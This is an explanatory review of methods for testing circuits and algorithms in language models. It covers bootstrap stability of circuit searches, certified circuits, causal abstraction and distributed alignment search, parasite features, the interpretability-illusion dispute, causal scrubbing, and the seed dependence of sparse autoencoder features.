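Makou and colleagues suspected that their repeated searches found different edges because they were drawing from a pool of interchangeable circuits, but sampling error could also explain the differences. Each search uses only some of the sentences that a behaviour covers, so its result is an estimate, and standard statistical methods can measure how much that estimate would change with different data.

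### From scores to a circuit

Many searches measure how much each edge affects the output on each prompt, average these effects over all the prompts, and keep the edges with the highest averages. The invented numbers below show how easily the selection of edges can change. In the final column, a second copy of prompt 2 replaces prompt 3.

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Average after the change |
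|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.45 |

A search that keeps two edges returns P and Q from the original prompts, but P and R after the change. The two circuits share only one of their three distinct edges, even though no average moved by more than 0.075.

Q and R might be interchangeable, so that P works with either one. Or the behaviour might depend on Q, with R scoring well on prompt 2 for some unrelated reason. The scores fit both explanations, but removing Q and R separately and then together would help to distinguish the two explanations.

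The bootstrap, a common statistical method, draws n prompts at random from a set of n, putting each one back before the next draw. Some prompts are usually repeated and others left out. Running the search on many such sets shows roughly how much the circuit would vary if the researcher had collected different prompts.

### Real variation and approximation error

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard used the bootstrap to study circuit searches. All three had worked on the earlier count of circuits in tiny networks. They first examined the scores of single edges in GPT-2 small, for the store sentences and the later-year task. For each prompt, they measured the exact effect of giving an edge its corrupted value and compared it with the estimate from EAP, the fast gradient method.

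The standard deviation of the exact effects was often close to half the mean. An edge can matter more in one sentence than in another, so this variation isn't measurement error. EAP's estimates varied even more relative to their mean, with a standard deviation that often exceeded it.

If the standard deviation is c times the mean, the average over n independent prompts has a standard error of c/√n times the mean. With 100 prompts, that is 5% for the exact effects (c = 0.5) and at least 10% for EAP (c = 1 or more). By this rough estimate, EAP needs at least four times as many prompts for the same relative precision. But more prompts won't correct a systematic error, such as the zero that EAP gives both inputs to an OR gate.

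### How much the circuits changed

Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG and related methods to find whole circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. They used three tasks: the store sentences, the later-year sentences and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and also tried new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts.

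They measured how much the circuits overlapped and calculated an error score, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. They didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts, so the table also gives averages without that task, recalculated from their results for each model.

| Change to the prompts | Overlap, all tasks | Overlap, without verb agreement | Error, all tasks | Error, without verb agreement |
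|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | Not tested | 0.80 | Not tested | 0.15 |

The bootstrap produced the least stable circuits, although it adds no new sentences. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust than the individual edges. But the error was also much higher with the bootstrap than with new datasets. For Llama-3.2-1B on the store sentences, it was 0.66 rather than 0.15. Repeated prompts alone seem unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the conditions may have differed in another way.

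The error matters because two circuits are rivals only if both are faithful. Llama's bootstrap circuits disagreed with the network on about two-thirds of the store sentences, so their low overlap (0.39) mostly shows that the search was failing. GPT-2 small's circuits had an error of only 0.11 and an overlap of 0.67, so some of them could be rivals.

Changing the settings of the search also changed the circuits. On the later-year task, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the instruction-trained Llama, and the circuits shared only three edges. Their errors were almost equal, at 0.20 and 0.19. However, one setting replaced the missing values with values from corrupted prompts and the other with averages, so the two circuits met different standards.

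In another experiment, the corrupted prompts were copies of the originals with random noise added to the numbers that represent each token. The circuits changed as the noise grew, and their overlap varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. Small and large amounts of noise evidently produce circuits with different edges.

Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings at once for the later-year task in GPT-2 small, which produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and the most common edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits. The small number of edges is some evidence that the searches detect real structure, though similar scoring methods could also share the same biases.

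### Similar scores from very different circuits

For the instruction-trained Llama on the store sentences, five settings returned circuits of 3 to 12 edges. All five had an error of 0.69 and, to two significant figures, the same divergence from the network's output probabilities. Perhaps so few edges barely affect the output, in which case the scores mostly reflect the network with everything ablated. A researcher should also score the empty circuit, which keeps no edges. If it scores as well as the five circuits, their scores are not evidence for any of them.

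This check is especially important for the most stable result, which came from GPT-2 small on verb agreement. Every bootstrap sample gave the same single-edge circuit. But another version of EAP-IG found a 21-edge circuit that did not include that edge. In a direct comparison, the single-edge circuit had an error of 0.06 and the 21-edge circuit had 0.05.

With a 10% tolerance on the error, both circuits are faithful. If the empty circuit is not faithful, the single edge is a minimal circuit, and the group of 21 must contain another minimal circuit. The network then has rival circuits even though the search returned the same one every time. If the empty circuit is also faithful, neither result is evidence of how the network chooses a verb.

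### What repeated runs can show

| | The search returns different circuits | The search returns the same circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The network has one minimal circuit | Too few prompts or poor estimates | The search may have found it |
| The network has several minimal circuits | Noise may move the search between them | The search always prefers one of them |

Méloux and colleagues similarly call instability consistent with non-identifiability (the lack of a unique answer) but not proof of it. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes clustered around more than one value. This might happen if the search were moving between distinct circuits, but a few edges near the cut-off could produce the same pattern.

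More data can make a search's result stable without ruling out a rival circuit. Suppose edge Q averages 0.40 over all possible prompts and edge R averages 0.375. With enough prompts, the search will almost always keep Q. That shows Q has the higher average, but not whether R could replace Q.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much their circuits change across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. That would be a sensible minimum for trusting a list of edges, but it can't test whether the circuit is unique.

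### Certified circuits

Another response is to keep only the components that recur. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) does this with a procedure that works with many existing searches. It deletes each prompt at random with probability p, runs the search on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. The procedure includes a component if it appears in more than a chosen share τ of the runs, and excludes it if it is missing from more than that share. Otherwise it abstains, which also leaves the component out of the circuit.

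The guarantee covers up to r changes to the list of prompts, where a change adds, removes or replaces one prompt. The value of r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down.

The formula holds because, with probability pʳ, a run deletes all the prompts involved in the changes, and the search then runs on the same data as before. The share of runs that include a component can therefore shift by at most 1 − pʳ. For the image networks, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. After one change, a component that had a share of 0.95 still has at least 0.55, which is a majority. Two changes could lower its share to 0.31, so the guarantee covers only one change.

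The proof shows that a certified component keeps its majority, but not that its share stays above τ. Suppose a change lowers its share from 96% to 94%. The procedure would then abstain and drop the component from the circuit. A component that had narrowly missed the threshold could also enter the circuit. Anani and colleagues say that the certified circuit remains unchanged, but their proof doesn't establish this.

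In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were much smaller than those from ordinary EAP-IG. Both kinds answered all the held-out prompts correctly.

| Task | Edges kept by EAP-IG | Edges kept after certification | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store sentences | 30% | 12.9% | 9 |
| Harder store sentences | 20% | 12.5% | 42 |
| Later year | 4% | 1.0% | 50 |

The largest guarantees depend on using very little data in each run. For the last two tasks, the procedure deleted each of the 100 prompts with probability 0.99, which leaves one prompt on average. About 37% of runs would have no prompts. If those runs returned no edges, no edge could appear in the required 85% or 90% of runs. The certified circuits must therefore depend on how the procedure handles empty runs. The store-sentence result is less affected, because each run kept about five prompts.

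High accuracy in the image tests doesn't show that a circuit reproduces the network, especially when the network itself does worse. For ResNet-101, a network that classifies photographs, the certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for the ordinary circuits and 78% for the whole network. But each circuit was for one class, such as crocodiles, and was tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%.

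Certification makes the search more repeatable. Across 40 random seeds, the certified image circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. But a repeatable search can still miss a rival circuit. In the earlier example with a, b and c, the procedure will certify {a, b} if the search always picks b. If the search picks b in half the runs and c in the other half, the procedure will certify only a, which can't produce the behaviour alone.

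Runs that omit an edge found in other runs are a good place to look for rival circuits. If nearly every run contains either edge b or edge c but almost none contains both, the two may be substitutes. A search that returns a fixed number of edges can create the same pattern, because two unrelated edges may alternate in the last place. The researcher therefore still needs a removal test.

### Edges that survive different settings

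*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the researcher's settings instead of the prompts. For each prompt, it builds one graph whose components are features that a separately trained model extracts from the activations. It then prunes that graph several times, using different thresholds for components and edges, and keeps only the edges that survive every pruning.

Parekh combines strict thresholds for components with loose ones for edges, and the reverse. If each setting were stricter than the last, the surviving edges would be those from the strictest setting. With nine combinations of thresholds, the set of surviving edges differed from every individual circuit for 42 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and for all 20 prompts in Llama-3.2-1B.

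To test whether the shared features matter, Parekh copied their activations from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random features. Copying all the features that survived in at least one setting moved it by 34.2. The shared features are clearly relevant, but copying them alone produced only 57% of the larger effect.

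An edge can survive every setting just because it has a large weight. In one test with 25 settings, the edges that always survived had about 70 times as much influence as those that survived only once. Parekh describes edges that survive at least half the settings, but not all, as alternative pathways. They may be, but their weights may also just be close to the thresholds. CIRCUS is useful for finding edges that depend on an arbitrary cut-off, but it doesn't test whether one edge can replace another.

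### Testing a published circuit

Resampling tests the search, but a researcher can also test a single circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposed three strict tests. Each has a null hypothesis that describes an ideal circuit, and the circuit being tested passes unless the data contradict that hypothesis.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Method |
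|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the network on 40% to 60% of inputs | Count how often each one scores higher |
| Independence | After the circuit's removal, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full network's | Measure the relationship, then shuffle the pairs of scores to see how strong it could be by chance |
| Minimality | Removing an edge from the circuit has a larger effect than removing a useless edge, more than 90% of the time | Add random paths to the circuit, remove one edge from each and use the effects for comparison |

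Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. The two from Tracr programs passed all three tests. A small transformer's circuit for continuing a repeated sequence passed the independence and minimality tests. The circuit for Python parameters passed only the minimality test. The published circuits for the store sentences and the later-year task failed all three. About 20% of the edges in the store-sentence circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

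The equivalence test depends on whether the circuit or the network scores higher, but not by how much. A circuit that scores 5 points too high on half the sentences and 5 points too low on the rest would pass, while one that always scores 0.01 too low would fail, even though its scores are much closer to the network's.

The independence test is the most relevant to rival circuits. Like Gao and colleagues' necessity check, it can detect a duplicate that shares nothing with the circuit, but it can miss a rival that shares some parts. A failure doesn't prove that a rival exists, because unusual names, for instance, could lower both scores even if the remaining network can't do the task.

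The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so if a circuit contains two substitutes, the test may call both of them unnecessary.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing one, because a test with too little data may miss a real difference. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss one.

They also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The store-sentence and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole network. This is good evidence that the published circuits aren't arbitrary, but almost no evidence against rivals, because a sample of 100 is very unlikely to include a rival when the number of possible circuits is enormous.

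### Networks with random weights

Another control changes the network instead of the circuit. In a well-known neuroscience demonstration, a careless analysis of brain scans appeared to find activity in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues, citing their group's 2025 paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that interpretability methods can produce "dead salmon" artefacts too. A method may find a convincing explanation even in a network with random weights.

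A researcher can check whether a circuit depends on training by running the same search, with the same prompts and settings, on a randomised copy of the network. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches its own network, so even a network that can't do the task may have a faithful circuit. If circuits of the same size are equally faithful in the trained and randomised networks, their faithfulness is poor evidence that training produced the mechanism. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix would give a closer comparison than drawing new random weights, because it keeps the weights' sizes but destroys most of what they compute.

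The same control can test stability. The most common edge in the 330 later-year circuits ran from one of the last MLP layers straight to the output. Edges like this may score highly because they act directly on the answer, whatever the task. If the same edges recur just as often in randomised networks, their stability probably comes from the architecture or the search method. If they recur only in the trained network, training is more likely the cause, but a trained network with two duplicate circuits could also give that result.

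## Tests of which algorithm a circuit runs

Researchers can agree on where a circuit is, and that training produced it, but still disagree about the algorithm it runs. The usual framework for testing this is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match its variables to parts of the network so that changing a part affects the output in the same way as changing the matching variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching effects don't by themselves determine where the network represents each variable. Stricter versions of causal abstraction therefore give each variable its own separate part of the network.

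### Swapping a value in a small sum

Suppose a network adds three whole numbers, x, y and z. We suspect that it first computes x + y, stores the result at a particular site, such as one neuron, and then adds z. To test this, we run the network on a source input, (5, 1, 2), and save the site's activation. We then run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), replacing the site's activation with the saved one. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a predicted result. If we are right, the network should add 6 from the source to 3 from the base and output 9.

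Other algorithms give the same answers on ordinary inputs but predict something different for this swap.

| Algorithm | What the site holds | Value in the source run | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add x and y, then z | x + y | 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Add y and z, then x | y + z | 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Add all three in one step | x + y + z | 8 | 8 |

Researchers score such tests by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the percentage of swaps whose output the algorithm predicts correctly.

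Two algorithms can predict the same output after a swap. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, for example, the first two algorithms in the table both predict 12. A high IIA is therefore evidence against a rival only if the test includes swaps on which the rival predicts a different output. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues could choose between the clock and the pizza because the two predict different logits.

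Even a perfect score doesn't exclude every rival algorithm. The network might hold x + y at one site and y + z at another, in which case each algorithm would pass at its own site. In one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found two algorithms that fitted perfectly. Researchers can also test only the algorithms they think of, and *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that testing the wrong hypotheses can miss the network's actual structure.

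### Searching for the right direction

A network may spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose the adding network has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = (x + y) + 2z and h₂ = 2(x + y) − z,

and outputs (3h₁ + h₂)/5, which equals x + y + z. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives the activations (9, 3), and the source input (5, 1, 2) gives (10, 10). Swapping h₁ alone changes the output to 6.6, and swapping h₂ alone changes it to 7.4. Neither matches the prediction of 9.

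The two activations still encode the sum x + y, but they do so jointly. Raising x + y by 1 adds (1, 2) to the pair of activations, and raising z by 1 adds (2, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so we can change the sum without changing z. The source's x + y is 3 higher than the base's, so we add 3 × (1, 2) to the base activations and get (12, 9). The output is then (36 + 9)/5 = 9, as predicted.

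Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such directions from examples. It rotates the activation space, swaps one or more of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and rotates back. It then compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch. In the original method, the researcher chooses how many coordinates represent each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that learns this number.

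*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments for two variables. One recorded whether two items were equal, and the other recorded whether one word implied another (lexical entailment), as "dog" implies "animal". But only the entailment representation broke down into smaller representations of which words were present.

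The same ambiguity can arise in addition. If a site stored x and y separately and a later step added them, swapping the whole site would still give 9, just as it would if the site stored their sum. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to look for a smaller part of the site that carries only x. Swapping that part would give 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

### When the mapping does the computing

DAS is a trained model, and its training rewards any mapping that makes the network's outputs match the algorithm's. A rotation has a limited ability to produce a match, but a more flexible mapping might perform the algorithm's computation itself.

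*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions, if there are no limits on the mapping between the algorithm and the network.

| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | The possible inputs could be put in a list, as all finite texts could |
| No lost information | Two different inputs never give the same activations at any layer |
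| Reachable outputs | At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output |
| Room for the steps | The algorithm's steps fit into the network in the right order |
| Success at the task | The network gives the right answers |

Roughly, the second condition means that each input produces different activations, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input from the activations and compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the mapping can produce activations that make the network give whatever output the algorithm predicts, because the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The mapping has to be reversible, and it can be, because activations vary continuously and there are only countably many inputs.

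The adding network with two hidden neurons fails the second condition, since (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give the activations (9, 3). The algorithm that starts by adding y and z predicts different outputs for these two inputs after the same swap, because their values of x differ. The network can't produce different outputs from identical activations, so no mapping, however complicated, can align that algorithm with these neurons. Language models are much less likely to fail this condition, so it is less useful for ruling out algorithms in them. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely loses no information about its input, if we ignore rounding. Theory gives a weaker guarantee that the third condition holds, although in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

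They also tested whether such mappings could be learned. A three-layer perceptron received four short vectors and had to output whether the first two and the last two were both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. With rotations, the IIA for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately fell substantially at the third layer, which seems to show where the network stops representing them separately. With a flexible non-linear mapping, IIA was close to perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated such a location. Flexible mappings also scored above 80% on a network with random weights.

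An algorithm that only copies the first vector stayed at about 50% with every kind of mapping. By the theorem, a perfect mapping exists, but training may not find it, and further experiments suggested that the mapping used here was too small.

For sentences like the store sentence, the proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but flexible mappings gave a perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer mapping scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. The mappings scored this high even though the networks didn't meet the theorem's fifth condition. A perfect score from a mapping this flexible is therefore not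 evidence that the model runs the algorithm.

### Limits, penalties and new cases

One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. The theorem doesn't cover rotations, and in the largest Pythia model the IIA of rotations roughly followed the model's performance during training. But restricting the mapping this way means assuming that the network stores variables along straight directions, and there is growing evidence that some variables aren't stored that way. Sutter and colleagues recommend the restriction only where there is reason to believe this assumption.

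Even a linear mapping can make a model appear to follow a rule that it doesn't follow. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, tested a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). A language model can have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and an unrelated one that makes a plural verb more likely. A mapping can link the two, so that swapping the gender pushes the activations along the verb direction. The researchers call such a link a parasite feature. They trained mappings that rotate the activations and then apply a linear transformation to only two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, the resulting swaps had strong effects on held-out sentences, although the model doesn't follow the rule.

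The same thing happened with a more plausible algorithm than the gender rule. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might do so by storing whether to carry a 1. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should give 81. Rotations couldn't reliably produce this result, but the slightly more flexible mappings could. Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the mapping used. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and about the same after removing two random dimensions. The model evidently doesn't need those dimensions to add, although self-repair could be hiding some of the loss.

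The geometry was also suspicious, because the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. By contrast, for real agreement between "key" or "keys" and the verb, the activations of singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. A parasite feature can even be the only mapping that fits, so uniqueness doesn't show that the network uses a mapping.

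*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) combines three restrictions. Each high-level variable gets a separate set of low-level parts, mappings score lower if they leave out real causal influences, and some tests change several variables at once. According to the paper, these restrictions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

Another reply is to penalise complicated mappings. This idea comes from work on probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can memorise the answers, so researchers have measured how much a probe can memorise, plotted its accuracy against its complexity, or counted the information needed to describe it. None of these methods became the accepted solution, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity.

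The complexity of the mapping was still informative in their own experiment. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, one- and two-layer mappings became sufficient, whereas the untrained model needed deeper ones. A researcher could report the simplest mapping that reaches a fixed score for both the trained model and a randomised copy. A large difference would suggest that training made the variable easier to find. This comparison wouldn't help a researcher choose between two algorithms that need equally simple mappings.

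The remaining reply is to test the mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA on the test sentences was low, so the flexible mapping had learned something about particular names. Testing on new names is probably the most useful check on memorisation, but it doesn't detect parasite features, which also worked on held-out sentences. The gender direction and the verb direction are both present in new sentences, so a false link between them generalises. New kinds of swap are a harder test than new sentences. For example, a mapping trained on swaps of one variable at a time could be tested on swaps of two together.

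### The dispute over dormant pathways

An earlier dispute concerned ordinary DAS. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that patching a direction can create a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃.

Unit h₁ is disconnected, since it varies with x but has no effect on the output. Unit h₂ is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always 0. The output therefore seems to depend on x only through h₃. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and we patch along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. The patch produces this output without changing h₃, because the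 difference in h₁ between the two inputs makes h₂ nonzero.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used DAS on the store sentences to look for a direction that records which name comes first. They searched MLP layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant in their circuit work, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

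| What they patched | Reduction in the lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP layer, the disconnected part is what the layer's output weights cancel. Nothing in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so there they used the part that doesn't affect where the name mover heads attend. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. They called the MLP direction an "interpretability illusion" and concluded that the residual-stream direction was genuine.

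Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label "illusion". (They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who studied group operations.) Their main example is the same copying network. Lowering h₂ by 1 while raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so even the direction of h₃, written (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing this part and patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The test for an illusion therefore also labels h₃ an illusion, although h₃ is obviously the unit that does the copying.

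This result depends on how we treat the remainder, which is shorter than the original direction. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, would make the loss larger. In this network, rescaling removes the loss, and the output reaches 5. But the supposedly illusory direction also reaches 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, while h₃ keeps 20%. Because the output is a single number, the connected parts of all directions differ only in length. The test therefore can't identify h₃ as the better direction in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion for a different reason. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small writes 768 numbers, so the test can be more informative there.

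They also questioned the evidence from real models. Flipping 4.2% of answers looked to them like a failure to find any structure. They noted that the right name's lead can halve with no change in behaviour, for instance when its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average lead is about 3.5 logits, so halving it is a substantial effect. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often carry the same signal, and three patches of this size would be enough to change the answer.

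Wu and colleagues had a stronger objection to an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as one that makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A direction trained on one pair is likely to overfit it. The algorithm under test was also only "return the source's answer", much like the site that holds x + y + z in the addition example. It would be surprising if such a simple algorithm fit nowhere.

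The two teams largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The teams disagree about whether a direction like the one in the MLP layer is part of the network's mechanism. In the copying network, the sum of h₁ and h₂ can be seen as contributing x to the output, while their difference contributes −x and h₃ contributes another x. Wu and colleagues hold that x − x + x copies the input in two ways, and that a method that finds both has found a fact about the network. Makelov and colleagues agree that the choice between the two directions is artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden units exchanges their roles.

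For GPT-2, however, they think exact cancellation is an unlikely mechanism. Their argument implies that a direction of this kind probably exists in every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be odd if all those layers took part. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones. This is their best evidence, because a direction that works with random weights is weak evidence about what the layer learned.

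*Parasite Features* treats these illusions as a special case of spurious swaps, which join two directions that operate independently in the model. A swap can be spurious even if neither direction is disconnected and the model uses both for other purposes. Other inputs may naturally produce the same activations, so checking for unusual activations won't always expose the problem. Deciding whether two directions operate independently is also difficult, and the paper offers only conditions that should generally be sufficient. Removing the direction and checking whether the behaviour survives is still a useful test, though self-repair can confound the result.

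### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test one or a few variables and leave the rest of the network alone. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, tests a whole hypothesis by replacing everything that could change without affecting the behaviour if the hypothesis were true. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes such a hypothesis as a claim about what information is present at every part of the model and how the model combines it.

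Suppose we claim that the adding network stores x + y at one site and z at another, and that nothing else matters. The procedure for the input (1, 2, 3) is as follows.

1. Give the first site its activation from another input with the same x + y, such as (0, 3, 7).
2. Give the second site its activation from another input with the same z, such as (9, 4, 3).
3. Give every part that we called irrelevant its activation from a random input.
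4. Apply the same rule to earlier steps. The part that supplies x to the first site can use any input in which x is 0, and the part that supplies y can use any input in which y is 3.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the scrubbed network's performance with the original's.

If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 6. If the first site held y + z, it would now hold 10 instead of 5, and the answer would change. Researchers often report the percentage of loss recovered, which is 100% when the scrubbed network performs as well as the original. Redwood Research used the method to study how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another network checks whether parentheses balance.

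Scrubbing can expose a duplicate circuit that a hypothesis leaves out. Suppose C₁ and C₂ each add 5 to the logit of "Mary", and our hypothesis includes only C₁. Scrubbing then replaces C₂'s activations with those from a random sentence, so C₂ may add 5 to the logit of another name, which ties with "Mary". The hypothesis does badly, which gives us a reason to look for what it omits. Replacing C₂'s activations with zeros instead would have left "Mary" ahead.

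Several kinds of wrong hypothesis still pass, including those that are too detailed. If the network keeps only x + y but we claim that it keeps x and y separately, we will swap activations only between inputs that match on both numbers, and the answer won't change. In the extreme case, we claim that every part depends on the entire input, so we can't swap anything and the hypothesis gets a perfect score without explaining anything.

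Scrubbing also uses the proposed variable only to group inputs that give it the same value. If y is 2 in every test input, "x + y" and "x" produce the same groups, so both hypotheses get the same score. Test inputs with different values of y would separate them. But "x + y" and "2(x + y)" always produce the same groups, so scrubbing can't show which of the two the site holds, whatever inputs we use.

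The average loss can also look right because errors cancel, with the scrubbed network doing better than the original on some inputs and worse on others, so researchers should compare the two input by input. Cancellation inside the network is harder to see. It can happen when two parts that are irrelevant under a hypothesis take their activations from the same random input. The effects of v₂ and v₃ cancelled this way in the six-component XOR network until each varied independently.

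## How the list of candidate components changes the answer

Researchers have to decide what counts as a component before they can swap, ablate or scrub one. When two components can substitute for each other, taking one off the list of candidates and switching it off is enough to single out one circuit. Some lists come from the network's design, such as its heads and neurons. Others come from training a second model, so they also depend on that training.

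| Candidate components | Where the list comes from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | The network's design | Work that several heads share, and separate jobs inside one layer |
| Neurons | The network's design | Variables spread over several neurons |
| Autoencoder features | A model trained to rebuild the activations at one site | The step that produced those activations, and whatever the model fails to rebuild |
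| Transcoder features | A model trained to imitate the MLP layers | How attention heads choose where to look, and whatever the model fails to imitate |
| Parameter components | A procedure that splits up the weight matrices | How the components combine inside neurons |

### A computation shared between heads

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and split its weights into small components. Among other behaviours, they examined attention to the previous token. In the second layer, one head gives most of its attention to the previous token on average, so a search over heads would probably select it. But several other heads also attend to the previous token.

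A head's attention scores come from comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query component and one key component with substantial weight in several heads of that layer. Ablating the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most other query components changed little. Subtracting the pair's contribution from the attention scores removed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

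If several heads can each pass on the previous token, a search over heads may find several minimal circuits. The query component the heads share could still be indispensable. This is a conjecture, since Bushnaq and colleagues didn't count circuits, but it suggests that a finer list of components won't always produce more rival circuits.

### Features that depend on the random seed

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a list of neurons hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small model that tries to replace this list with a clearer one. It rebuilds an activation x as

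x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a learned direction, each f says how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error and the number or size of the nonzero f's, so only a few features are active at once. The whole set of features is called a dictionary, and the researcher chooses its size.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the dictionary depends on the random seed. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same MLP layer of Pythia 160M, with the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the seed. They then paired every feature in one with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the directions that detect the features and once with the directions d. They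 counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the shared fraction was 30%. This fraction fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the size of the feature activations, was more stable than the newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active.

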